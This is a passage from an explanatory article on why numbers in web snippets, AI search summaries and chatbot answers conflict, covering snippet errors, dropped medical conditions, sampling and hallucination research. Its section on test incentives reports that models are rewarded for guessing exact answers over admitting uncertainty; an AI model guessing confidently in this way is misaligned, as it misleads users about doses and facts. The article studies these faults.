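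The low count of misinformation is still informative, because the question collections offered plenty of opportunities for false answers to turn up. Cattan and colleagues think misinformation is rare among the top ten results because search engines push unreliable pages down. However, annotators could notice a false number only if another page disagreed with it. If all ten results repeated the same mistake, they would probably have put the query in the "no conflict" group. So the benchmark suggests that a false page is seldom the main reason prominent pages disagree, but it doesn't show that the numbers on those pages are nearly always right.

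### Can a language model tell why sources disagree?

Language models can often identify the type of conflict, but they make many mistakes. Cattan and colleagues gave five models the queries, the search results and definitions of the five types. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the same type as the annotators for 65.3% of queries, compared with 35% for always answering "no conflict".

In October 2026, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues repeated the test with newer systems in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* They used 52 queries to choose their settings and the other 406 for the results. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the type correctly for 70.0% of these, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also tried 11 specialised classifiers, which assign probabilities to a fixed list of options and do not write text. These were right for between 50.0% and 67.0% of queries, and nearly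 all of them did at least about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, at a much lower cost. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell to 66.7% when it was allowed to reason for longer.

The systems made little use of publication dates. When Khatri and colleagues removed every date that accompanied the search results, accuracy did not change significantly for any of the 11 classifiers or for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers suggest that the systems recognise outdated pages from the text itself, including phrases such as "as of". This would work well for a page that gives 258 visitors "as of May 2022", but less well for an old medicine page that gives a limit of eight pills with no date beside it.

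False sources were harder to detect. CONFLICTS has too few of them for a meaningful score, so Khatri and colleagues took 96 queries on which the sources agreed and rewrote one source in each to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of the altered sets as misinformation, and wrongly gave that label to 3.1% of the originals. The classifiers detected between 7.3% and 66.7% of the altered sets, and the one that detected the most also wrongly flagged 17.7% of the originals.

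Knowing the type of conflict improves models' answers, though estimates of how much vary widely. In the original study, models that received only the question and the sources treated the conflict appropriately in 59–68% of their answers. When Cattan and colleagues also told the models the correct type, that share rose by about 24 points on average, to 88–91%. When the models first had to work out the type themselves, the gain was about 9 points.

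The 24-point improvement is in how well answers handle a disagreement, not in how often they contain the right fact. On questions with a single correct answer, the models included it about 87% to 92% of the time without any help, and knowing the type of disagreement made little difference. Much of the improvement came from contested questions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with extra reasoning, the share of appropriate answers rose from 36.2% to 87.9% on contested questions, but only from 83.3% to 94.7% on complementary information and from 74.2% to 80.3% on outdated or false information. Disagreements about doses, durations and dates often belong to the last two groups, so answers about them would probably improve by less than 24 points.

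The newer study found a smaller overall gain. Khatri and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write answers with and without the correct type, and the share of appropriate answers rose from 87.9% to 95.3%, or 7.4 points. With a second language model as judge, the gain was 5.7 points. In the original study, the same model had scored only 65.7% without help, so the new judge was probably more lenient and left less room for improvement. For outdated information, the share rose more than average, from 72.7% to 87.3%. But when the answering model received a type predicted by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gain was 3.7 points under one judge and zero under the other.

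Treating every disagreement as a factual dispute, in which only one source is right, can also make answers less accurate. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that detects a conflict, classifies it and then chooses how to resolve it. Removing the classification step made the system treat every conflict as a factual dispute, and the share of correct answers fell from 71.4% to 63.5%. The test used 500 questions, and a language model had inserted most of the conflicts, which may make them easier to classify than natural ones.

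### One number, a range or several numbers?

An answer should give one number when the sources agree, when a newer figure has replaced the others, or when the competing figures are false. Models tend to say too much in these cases. Cattan and colleagues read 40 inappropriate answers from their best model and found that it often hedged or listed several possibilities when the sources agreed or differed only in age. If the number is likely to change again, the answer should include the number's date, as in "279 as of March 2024".

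It is better to give several numbers when each is correct under a different condition. For paracetamol, the Mayo Clinic's *Proper Use* page gives 4,000 mg as the most that is safe in one day from all medicines, and 3,000 mg as the maximum for Extra Strength Tylenol. Models tend to leave out valid numbers in such cases. For complementary information, the most common fault Cattan and colleagues found was an answer that gave only one of the valid options.

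No short answer can cover every condition, which for paracetamol would include the product, country, age, weight, other medicines, liver health and alcohol use. A chatbot can ask which product the person has, but a search summary has to answer at once, so it could give the limits for the most common products and tell the reader to follow the packet. If there is room for only one number, the choice should depend on what could happen if it is wrong for the reader. An American with Extra Strength Tylenol who reads "4,000 mg" may take two caplets too many, while a British reader who sees "3,000 mg" will at worst take less than the NHS allows and get less pain relief.

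A range suits a quantity that varies under the same conditions, such as how long baby acne lasts, but it is misleading when its two ends belong to different situations. For someone taking American Extra Strength Tylenol, the limit is 3,000 mg a day, so "3,000 to 4,000 mg a day" would wrongly suggest that they can choose any amount in between. "3 to 10 days" would be just as unhelpful, because no health authority mentioned here recommends, say, a week.

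## What happens to a number when it is copied or summarised from a page?

An answer can mislead even when the web page it is based on gives the right number and the context needed to interpret it. Copying usually keeps the digits intact but can separate them from the words that explain them. Summarising can do the same, and because a language model writes new sentences, a summary can also combine two numbers, attach a number to the wrong thing or introduce one that no source contains.

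### How Google chooses what to copy

To make a featured snippet, Google chooses a page, then a passage on that page, and usually a few words of the passage to highlight. It has not published the full method but has explained parts of it, sometimes after a mistake.

Google says on its help page that it picks snippets by how well they answer the question and how helpful they are. When little has been written about the exact question, the best match may answer a broader one. In a 2018 blog post, Google gave the example of the search "How did the Romans tell time at night", which returned a snippet about sundials. Many pages discussed how the Romans told time in general, but fewer covered the night, so Google's systems assigned higher confidence to the general answer. The source page mentioned water clocks, which work in the dark, but the snippet left them out.

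In the same way, a number can lose the condition that limits when it applies. If a hundred pages give the usual dose of a medicine and three give the dose for people with kidney disease, a search that mentions kidney disease could still return the usual dose.

A passage taken from a correct page can still mislead if it leaves out the surrounding context. Search Engine Roundtable's *More From Google On Passage Indexing vs Featured Snippets* (2020) reports that Martin Splitt of Google said the system finds a self-contained piece of information on a page and may pull it out. For example, "Take two tablets every six hours" looks self-contained, even if the paragraph above it limits the advice to adults.

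Researchers who build similar systems do publish their methods. To assemble their collection of conflicting search results, Cattan and colleagues cut each page into windows of 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each window began 256 tokens after the previous one, so neighbouring windows overlapped. A program turned the question and each window into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and scored each window by multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results:

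*score = q₁w₁ + q₂w₂ + … + qₙwₙ*

Here *q* is the list for the question and *w* is the list for the window. The researchers kept the text with the highest scores.

Window size limits how far apart a number and its condition can be and still appear together. Two words up to 256 tokens apart always share at least one window, and those 512 or more tokens apart never do. If a page says only at the top that it is for adults, a window from further down will not contain that statement. Featured snippets are much shorter than 512 tokens, so they can omit a condition only a sentence away from the number, as happened with the baby cereal passage.

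This kind of score also measures how closely a passage matches the question, not whether its author agrees with the number in it. A sentence that recommends 10 minutes can score about the same as one that quotes and rejects that recommendation.

The highlight is even shorter. For the search "how long does it take for light from the sun to reach earth", Google highlighted "8 and ⅓ minutes". That works well because the time hardly varies. Doses and cooking times depend on more factors, which may be why numeric mismatches were more common between highlighted answers in the audit by Hu and colleagues. The highlight can also omit the unit. For example, a table of doses may give "mg" only in a column heading, so a highlight of a single cell would contain just the number.

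### "About 5 minutes" for caramelised onions

In 2017, the journalist Tom Scocca searched Google for "how long does it take to caramelize onions" and got the answer "about 5 minutes". Google attributed the answer to an article Scocca had written for Slate in 2012 to show that such times were false. He described this in his Gizmodo article *Google's Algorithm Is Lying to You About Onions*.

Recipes often claimed that onions caramelise in 5 or 10 minutes. When Scocca timed it for Slate, it took 28 minutes at the highest possible heat with constant stirring, and 45 minutes with a gentler method. A New York Times recipe he quoted allowed about 5 minutes for the onions to soften and brown, then "about 5 minutes longer" for them to caramelise, or about 10 minutes in total.

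Google had found a good page, since Scocca's measurements were in the same article, but it chose the wrong passage. It copied the recipe quotation without the surrounding text, which explained that the claim was untrue. According to Quartz, the snippet contained both five-minute steps, but the highlight omitted the second. Google's highlighted answer was therefore half the recipe's time, which Scocca had quoted because it was far too short. His own measurements were 5.6 and 9 times as long as the highlighted answer.

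After Scocca complained in Gizmodo, Google replaced the snippet with a more relevant passage from the same article.

### What has changed in snippets since 2017

Google has since addressed some of these faults. By early 2018, it let people choose between snippets for some questions whose answers depend on the searcher's situation. For example, someone who searched for "how to setup call forwarding" could pick their phone company. The same format would suit questions about a dose that depends on age.

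Google also began to show more than one snippet for ambiguous searches. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Google Multifaceted Featured Snippets Focuses On Multi-Intent Queries* (2018) gives the example "garden needs full sun?" The searcher might want a list of plants that need full sun, or might want to know how many hours of sun count as full sun.

In 2022, Google announced that it was using an AI model called MUM to check whether the highlighted words match a consensus among other high-quality sources, even if those sources word it differently. This could catch a number that one page got wrong or that Google copied out of context.

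However, the check depends on the other sources being right. It might not have caught the onion error in 2017, because so many recipes gave 5 or 10 minutes. It would have a better chance now, because the New York Times began publishing accurate times after Scocca's article. Agreement between sources also can't restore a missing condition. Many good pages may agree on the usual adult dose of a medicine, but that dose may still be wrong for a child.

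Google's current rules also forbid snippets that contradict well-established or expert consensus on public interest topics, including medical and scientific ones. This rule covers a dose of medicine but probably not a cooking time. Google relies on user reports to find snippets that break its rules.

It is hard to tell how often snippets were wrong at the time of the onion case. In a 2018 post, Google cited a 2017 test by Stone Temple, an outside company, that put the accuracy of featured snippets and related formats at 97.4%, or about one wrong answer in 38. Google did not explain in the post how Stone Temple judged accuracy, which matters because the onion snippet was wrong even though it copied the page's words faithfully.

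### Dates and doses without their context

Copied text can also leave out the event, year or group of people that a number belongs to. Cattan and colleagues found the three Toyota dates, each for a different event, in the short extracts below ordinary search results. Like featured snippets, these extracts show only a small part of each page. The researchers found that the extracts often omitted the context needed to explain a disagreement, so they retrieved the full pages and used longer 512-token windows.

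A missing condition matters more when the number is a dose. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld, 2024) describes a Google search for "folate daily for pregnancy" that returned two extracts with doses that differed tenfold. One gave 400 micrograms. Nearby text on the source page dated that recommendation to 1992, so even a reader who opened the page could not tell from the passage whether it still applied. The other gave 4,000 micrograms, which was only for pregnancies at higher risk of a neural tube defect (a serious malformation of the baby's brain or spine).

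The two doses do not contradict each other, because the larger one is for a specific group. But Google showed only a page title and an organisation's name beside each extract, so a reader could not have known this from the results. Glassman, who ran the search, noticed the tenfold gap, opened both pages and learned that the right dose depends on a risk she had not thought to ask about. If the extracts had given 400 and 600 micrograms, she might not have looked further.

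Missing units could have hidden the difference or even reversed it. The larger dose, 4,000 micrograms (4 milligrams), might appear as "4" on one page, and the smaller dose, 400 micrograms, as "400" on another.

Matching answers can be more misleading than conflicting ones if they share a source. Glassman also searched for how the chance of fraternal twins changes with the mother's age. Google's AI-written answer gave rates of 6.9%, 6.8%, 5.1% and 5.9% for different age groups over 35. Further down, a copied passage gave the same rates, formatted slightly differently. The figures in both answers came from the same website, so their agreement only looked like independent confirmation.

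When Glassman opened the source, she found that the rates applied only to women who had used assisted reproduction, in which clinics often transfer several embryos at once. Both answers had also left out the page's rate for women under 35, which was higher than any of the others. Without it, readers would probably assume that younger women have fewer twins, and take the figures as proof that the chance of twins rises with age. Natural twin rates do rise with age, according to Glassman and colleagues, but these figures don't show it.

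Comparing the two answers would have shown no numeric mismatch. Glassman noticed the problem because her browser scrolled to the copied text and highlighted it, and the explanation missing from that text was nearby. If the explanation had been at the other end of a long page, she might never have seen it.

### How summarising changes numbers

AI Overviews, which are summaries written by a language model, appeared on 43% of searches in July 2026, up from 15% a year earlier, according to Similarweb data reported in TechNews' *Google 從「網路入口」變「終點站」，AI 搜尋繼續改變上網方式* (2026).

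Summaries commonly merge separate figures into a range. Scocca measured 28 minutes for one method of caramelising onions and 45 for a gentler one, but the Quartz article reported that caramelising takes at least 28 minutes and possibly as many as 45. Both figures are accurate, but a cook who uses the gentler method and expects to finish in 28 minutes will have to wait another 17. A journalist wrote that summary, so the error is not unique to language models.

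A summary can also attach a number to the wrong subject. If it swapped the American daily limits for Regular Strength Tylenol (3,250 mg) and Extra Strength (3,000 mg), both limits would be wrong even though both numbers appear on the labels. Software that only checks whether the numbers appear in the source would not detect the error.

Some numbers in a summary appear in none of the cited sources. They may be invented, but they can also be correct calculations. For example, a good summary of the New York Times recipe would give a total of 10 minutes, although the recipe lists only two 5-minute steps. A number can also come from a source that the summary doesn't cite. Xu and colleagues found that Google takes the temperatures and wind speeds in weather overviews from its own weather data feeds, not from the text of the cited pages.

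The remaining change is dropping a condition, such as age or sex. The number stays the same, so the omission is easy to miss even with the source open.

### Normal ranges for liver tests

In January 2026, a Guardian investigation highlighted AI Overviews that had dropped conditions of this kind, including the answer to "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". According to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*, experts warned that seriously ill people could wrongly think their results were normal and miss follow-up appointments.

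Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, raised two further problems. A liver function test is a collection of different blood tests, and Google listed them in bold with their numbers, which made it easy to miss that the numbers might not be the right ones for a particular test. The overviews also did not warn that people with serious liver disease can have normal results, and adding ranges for every age and sex would not have supplied that warning.

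Google removed the overviews for this question and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that neither search produced an overview any longer. But searches for "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" still produced overviews, which Google said it was reviewing. At first, the removal therefore applied only to particular wordings.

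Google told The Independent that it does not comment on individual removals, and that it works on broad improvements when overviews miss context. It said its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances "the information was not inaccurate" and high-quality websites supported it.

The British Liver Trust criticised the ranges themselves as well as the missing context. Its chief executive, Pamela Healy, said in a statement that the ranges Google called normal could differ drastically from the accepted ones (British Liver Trust, 2026). Neither the statement nor The Independent's article gives the ranges that Google displayed, so the size of the differences is unclear. Google's reply was about the investigation's examples as a group, and it said only "in many instances", so some may have been wrong. A range that Google copied correctly from a good website could also be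 wrong for many of the people who read it.

The British Liver Trust says it identified the problem in early 2025, most of a year before Google acted. Its statement also cites a survey of members of the Patient Information Forum, a network for organisations that produce health information. In that survey, 49% of respondents had seen inaccuracies or misinformation about their own subject in AI Overviews. The survey counted people who had seen at least one error, so it does not measure how often overviews are wrong.

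The dispute continued in November 2026, when Liver UK (2026) announced that it had joined other health charities in an open letter to the UK's Minister for AI. The charities asked for safety standards for AI-generated health information and for monitoring of its effects on patients.

### How often do the cited pages support a summary?

Individual cases can't show how common these faults are. The audit by Xu and colleagues gives a broader measure, but it covers claims of every kind, not just numbers. From March 13 to April 21, 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches from a US location, which produced 7,583 AI Overviews. Just over half of the searches were about sports.

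A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split each overview into single claims, about 13 on average, and then compared every claim with the text of the cited pages.

| Label | What the cited pages contain | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A direct statement of the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | Support in broader or less precise terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Conflicting information about the claim | 1.4% |
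| Incorrect | A statement that contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Nothing about the claim | 7.0% |

The last three labels add up to 11.0% of claims, although the social media and video pages that the researchers left out might support up to half of these. About 58% of the overviews lacked proper support for at least one claim, but fewer than 3% lacked it for more than half of their claims.

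More credible sources alone would not fix this, since Xu and colleagues found little relationship between the credibility of the cited websites and how well an overview matched them.

The researchers also compared their checker with human judgements. In a sample of 100 overviews, only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but the model had missed 273 facts, about one in six. In a separate sample of 100 verdicts, people agreed with 98, and both mistakes favoured the overview. With only 20 verdicts for each label, that sample gives a rough idea of how many errors remain among the 82,933 claims labelled "clear".

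Xu and colleagues do not report how many of the unsupported claims contained numbers, and the 11.0% cannot be used in place of that figure. They instructed the model to extract quantities and dates but to leave out advice and recommendations. "The daily limit is 3,000 mg" would count as a claim, but "take no more than six caplets a day" might not, so the audit may have missed many doses.

The checker was instructed to mark a claim as incorrect if the source gave the same values but assigned them to different things, so it should have caught a swap like the one between the two Tylenol limits. It was probably less strict about added precision. If a page gave a recovery time as "several weeks" and the overview gave "three weeks", the checker could have labelled the claim "vague", which counts as supported.

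In the climate category, by contrast, only 48.2% of claims had support. The category consisted largely of weather searches, and Xu and colleagues attribute the low figure to forecasts that changed before they collected the cited pages. A high failure rate for claims with numbers could therefore reflect the delay in collecting pages as much as the quality of the summary.

The audit found that sources supported 94.8% of health claims, the highest share of any category, although only 74 of the overviews were about health. It did not test whether an overview had left out something the reader needed. If a page gave separate liver ranges for men and women, and an overview copied only the men's range without saying it was for men, the checker could have found the numbers on the page and labelled the claim "clear".

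## Why can a language model give a different number each time it is asked?

A language model can give different numbers for the same question even when it has no web page to copy or summarise. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author of their paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. In three separate attempts, it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three dates were wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

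### Sampling and the chance of disagreement

The software around a language model usually picks each piece of the answer, or token, at random according to the model's probabilities. This is called sampling. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

*P(answer) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ given t₁) × P(t₃ given t₁ and t₂) × …*

Suppose someone asks how long a rash lasts, and the model gives "7 days" a probability of 0.6, "10 days" 0.3 and "14 days" 0.1. Two runs agree if both give 7, both give 10 or both give 14. If the runs are independent, the chance that both give a particular answer is its probability squared. Adding the squares gives the chance of agreement, and the rest is the chance of disagreement:

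*P(disagree) = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)*

*1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54*

Two runs would disagree 54% of the time, even though one answer is twice as likely as the next. With three runs, the chance that at least one differs from the others rises to about 76%.

The formula assumes that each run is a new conversation. If someone repeats the question in the same chat, the first answer is part of the text and affects the second. Answers that mean the same thing, such as "7 days" and "one week", must also count as the same answer.

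The chance that two different models agree is the sum of *pᵢ × qᵢ* over all possible answers, where *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the probabilities the two models give to answer *i*. If a second model gave the three durations probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, it would disagree with the first 79% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also asked three chatbots about Kalai's dissertation, and the answers gave its year as 2002, 2005 and 2007. The correct year is 2001.

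Three different answers are also evidence that the model gave no single answer a high probability. If DeepSeek-V3 had given one birthday a probability of 0.9, three runs would have produced three different dates less than 3% of the time.

### Why facts without a pattern are hard to learn

A model first learns from a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Some of what it learns follows patterns, so a model that has seen enough English can recognize "greatings" as a misspelling even if it has never seen it before. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so seeing a million people's birthdays doesn't help a model predict someone else's.

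Kalai and colleagues compare two tasks, writing a true statement and judging whether a given statement is true. They prove that, under certain conditions, a pretrained model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in judging. For example, a model that can only guess whether a given birthday is correct will be wrong half the time when judging birthdays and nearly always wrong when writing one.

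The next step is to estimate how often a model will meet a fact it has not seen. Suppose its training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once, here 20%. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, this share also estimates the chance that the next birthday to come up will be one that the text has not yet mentioned. So if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full result is:

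*error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ*

*W* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures how poorly calibrated the model is. A calibrated model's probabilities match how often things happen; for example, it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. With 100 million examples, the two middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, which leaves a minimum of about 18% for a calibrated model. With a million examples, they subtract about 12 points in total, so the minimum is much lower.

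The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and that people ask about the same things the text covers, in the same proportions. It also assumes that each question has one correct answer, which can be written in only one way and is unrelated to the answers to other questions. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when real text breaks these assumptions. They also show that a calibrated model can come close to the proof's minimum error rate.

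The result covers only pretraining. Developers train models further before release, which can reduce errors. A program that answered from a fixed list of facts and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent a birthday, but it would not be calibrated in this sense.

### Does this apply to doses and durations?

The singleton result mostly does not apply to doses of common medicines. Kalai and Vempala (2024), who proved an earlier version of it in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, conclude that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about facts that tend to appear more than once, or about facts that follow rules, such as arithmetic. The daily limits for paracetamol appear on many websites. Doses also partly follow rules, since they are often multiples of a tablet's strength or depend on body weight.

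The result applies better to rare combinations. Many pages give the usual adult dose of a common drug, but perhaps only one gives the dose of a rarely used drug for a child with kidney disease. Developers also remove duplicate pages from their training text, so a fact that appears in fifty copies of one leaflet may count only once.

A model can get a fact wrong even if it appears repeatedly in the training text. Kalai and Vempala expected titles of research articles to appear several times in training text, yet models were notorious for inventing them. They suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store every title along with everything else. A model can also repeat common errors, such as the wrong cooking times that recipes give for caramelised onions.

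For doses, the bigger problem may be that the numbers repeated across sources differ. Suppose 60% of the relevant pages give 4,000 mg as the daily limit for paracetamol, 30% give 3,000 mg and 10% give 3,250 mg. If a model reproduced those proportions, two of its answers would differ 54% of the time, even though it invented none of the numbers and each was correct for some product or country. The singleton result does not cover this case because it assumes each question has one correct answer.

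### Why an exact guess scores better than a range

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" or give a range, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this. Developers compare models by their test scores, and the usual test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If a model can only narrow a birthday down to autumn, its best strategy is always to name an exact date, because "September 30" has roughly a 1 in 91 chance of earning the point and "sometime in autumn" earns nothing.

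The same scoring gives no credit for asking which Tylenol product a person has, so answering only "4,000 mg" has a higher expected score.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests. Nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for "I don't know", though perhaps less than for a fair answer with invented details.

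They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty to match. If the threshold is *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs 1 point. A model that is 60% sure of "7 days" should then answer, because it can expect 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points and the expected score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so it should decline. (The paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2, which does not match its own formula.)

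This argument about incentives explains why models can still guess after training, but it does not measure how much of the guessing comes from test scores. The incentive remains when a model searches the web, since it can still score higher by guessing when the search finds no clear answer.

### How often do current models guess?

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures guessing with factual questions on subjects that include health, law and business. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, calls its measure the hallucination rate:

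*hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)*

The table's figures for the two GPT-6.2 models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 17, 2026). The others come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 28, 2026).

| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
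| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

When GPT-6.2 Astra failed to give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time instead of a partial answer or none. The 59% is a share of those failures, not of all questions. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly.

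The share of all questions answered wrongly is much lower. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on 58% of questions and wrong on about 5%, which is 11% of the remaining 42%. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 has to be calculated from its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50% imply that it was right on about 65% of questions and wrong on about 17%.

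The leaderboard's ranking also depends on how answers are scored. In early November, Claude Fable 5.1 had the most correct answers, at 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had fewer correct answers but the highest net score, at 54.

Some incentives are changing. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) assigned 5% of the new version of its main index to avoiding wrong answers, although the share of correct answers on the same test counts for 10%.

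These rates cover facts of every kind and may be higher or lower for doses and dates. Each model's rate is also based on different questions, because it depends only on those the model did not answer correctly, and a model that answers more questions correctly is left with harder ones.

### A bias towards small digits

When a model is unsure of a number, some digits may be more likely than others. In many collections of real numbers, small digits come first more often than large ones. Benford's law gives the probability that a number begins with the digit *d*:

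*P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)*

Under Benford's law, about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) found a similar pattern in a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text and tested whether models reproduce it when they shouldn't.

The test set covered seven kinds of arithmetic and number-sequence problems, with over 1,000 examples of each. Every digit from 0 to 9 appeared equally often in the correct answers, so an unbiased model would produce each digit about 10% of the time. All the open models tested overproduced small digits. For Mistral-7B, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the output, while 8 and 9 were much too rare. The bias was stronger at the first wrong digit of an incorrect answer, so it seems to matter most when the calculation has already gone wrong.

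Shao and colleagues traced the bias largely to the models' later layers, then switched off the 0.01% of neurons there that most favoured the digit 1. On a task that involved rounding roots to whole numbers, this cut the share of 1s in Mistral-7B's answers from 21.6% to 10.7%, but accuracy fell by 0.08 percentage points. Across four models and four tasks, accuracy rose in 11 of the 16 combinations, fell in 4 and stayed the same in 1, and no change was larger than 1.5 percentage points. Switching off the neurons corrected up to 5% of answers on a task but also made some correct answers wrong.

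The bias is therefore a small part of why these models get arithmetic wrong. Shao and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the training text causes the bias, which would require training models on text with different digits. The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

The experiment did not test recalled facts such as doses or dates. A bias towards small digits might help with such facts, because if real doses begin with 1 more often than with 9, a guess that begins with 1 is more likely to be right. The bias does harm in the experiment partly because the researchers made every digit equally common.

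### How the splitting of numbers into tokens can matter

Some models treat each digit as a separate token, while others combine several digits in one. Earlier researchers, cited by Shao and colleagues, attributed some numerical errors to unsuitable splitting of numbers into tokens. Such splitting does not seem to explain the bias towards small digits, which also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo, whose tokens can hold several digits.

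In a clearer case, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The answer is 1, but in ten attempts the model gave 2 or 3. Models may receive the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which partly hides the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, overcame this obstacle by spelling the word letter by letter, and it counted correctly.

The way a number is split into tokens can also change the answer when a system always takes the most probable next token instead of sampling. Suppose a model gives the daily limit for paracetamol as 4000 mg with probability 0.40, 3000 mg with 0.35 and 3250 mg with 0.25. If its tokens hold three digits, the candidates for the first token are "400", "300" and "325", so it chooses "400" and ends up with 4000. If every digit is a separate token, the first choice is between "3", with a combined probability of 0.60,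 and "4", with 0.40. It chooses "3" and ends up with 3000, although 4000 is the most probable number. With random sampling, the split would not affect how often the model gives each limit. These probabilities are invented, so the example doesn't show how often splitting changes an answer in practice.

### How the wording of the question affects the number

All the probabilities depend on the question, so a change in wording can change the most likely answer even if the meaning stays the same. Artificial Analysis (2026) tests this with 120 questions. It reorders the options, swaps their labels or negates yes/no questions, then measures how much the model's probabilities change. The test uses fixed options, so its results are weak evidence of how much rewording changes a dose that a model has to recall.

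A number in the question may have a stronger effect. "Is the limit 4,000 mg a day?" adds a number to the text that the model continues, and writers often repeat or confirm a number they have just mentioned. This question could therefore make 4,000 a more likely answer than "What is the daily limit?" would.

A question can also assume a number. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". There are no such elves, but the natural continuation is a list of names, because writers rarely stop mid-sentence to say they have no idea. Similarly, "Why does this rash last three weeks?" assumes a duration, and the model may explain it without checking whether it is correct.

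Models can also pick up the wrong number from a question that contains several. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, Llama 3.1 8B had to double the last number in a list that ended with 1.81 and 8.26, but it took 1.81 as the last number. This is a single error by a small model on a task that required it to use the numbers given, so it is weak evidence about recalled facts. A direct test would compare the answers to a question about the same dose when the question contains no number, a low number or a high number.

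The requested format also matters. The birthday question asked for a day and a month, so "autumn" would not have been a valid answer. A person who wants to know how uncertain a number is can ask for a range and what the number depends on. Specifying missing conditions, such as the product and country for a paracetamol limit, should also reduce disagreement, because fewer answers fit the question.

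### What happens when randomness is set to zero?

Developers can control the randomness of sampling with a setting called temperature. For an answer that fits in one token, a temperature *T* changes each probability as follows:

*new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + … + pₙ^(1/T))*

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make the most likely answer even more likely, and by convention a temperature of zero means always choosing it. The table applies this to the rash example, assuming the correct answer is 10 days.

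| Temperature | 7 days | 10 days (correct) | 14 days | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 35% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As the temperature falls, the answers become more consistent and less accurate. At zero, the model gives the same wrong answer every time. If 7 days were correct, accuracy would rise from 60% to 100% instead. Lowering the temperature therefore raises accuracy when the most likely answer is right and lowers it when that answer is wrong, and the user can't tell which from the answer alone. At a temperature of zero, DeepSeek-V3 would probably have given one birthday instead of three different ones, but that date would still have been a guess.

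Even at a temperature of zero, a model may not give the same answer every time. Computers may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. The developer may also update the model, or a web search may return different pages. Most chatbot users can't change the temperature, but they can ask the question again in a new conversation to see whether the number changes.

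## How much do AI answers about medicine doses vary?

When researchers asked chatbots the same difficult dosing question three times, the highest daily dose was on average 1.5 to 5.7 times the lowest, depending on the chatbot. The questions, from *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026), were about antibiotics for critically ill patients whose kidneys had suddenly stopped working properly. Experts also disagree about such doses, so the figures may overstate how much answers vary for common medicines. On everyday questions about painkillers, language models give the same answer far more often, but that answer is frequently wrong.

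### Three patients with kidney injury

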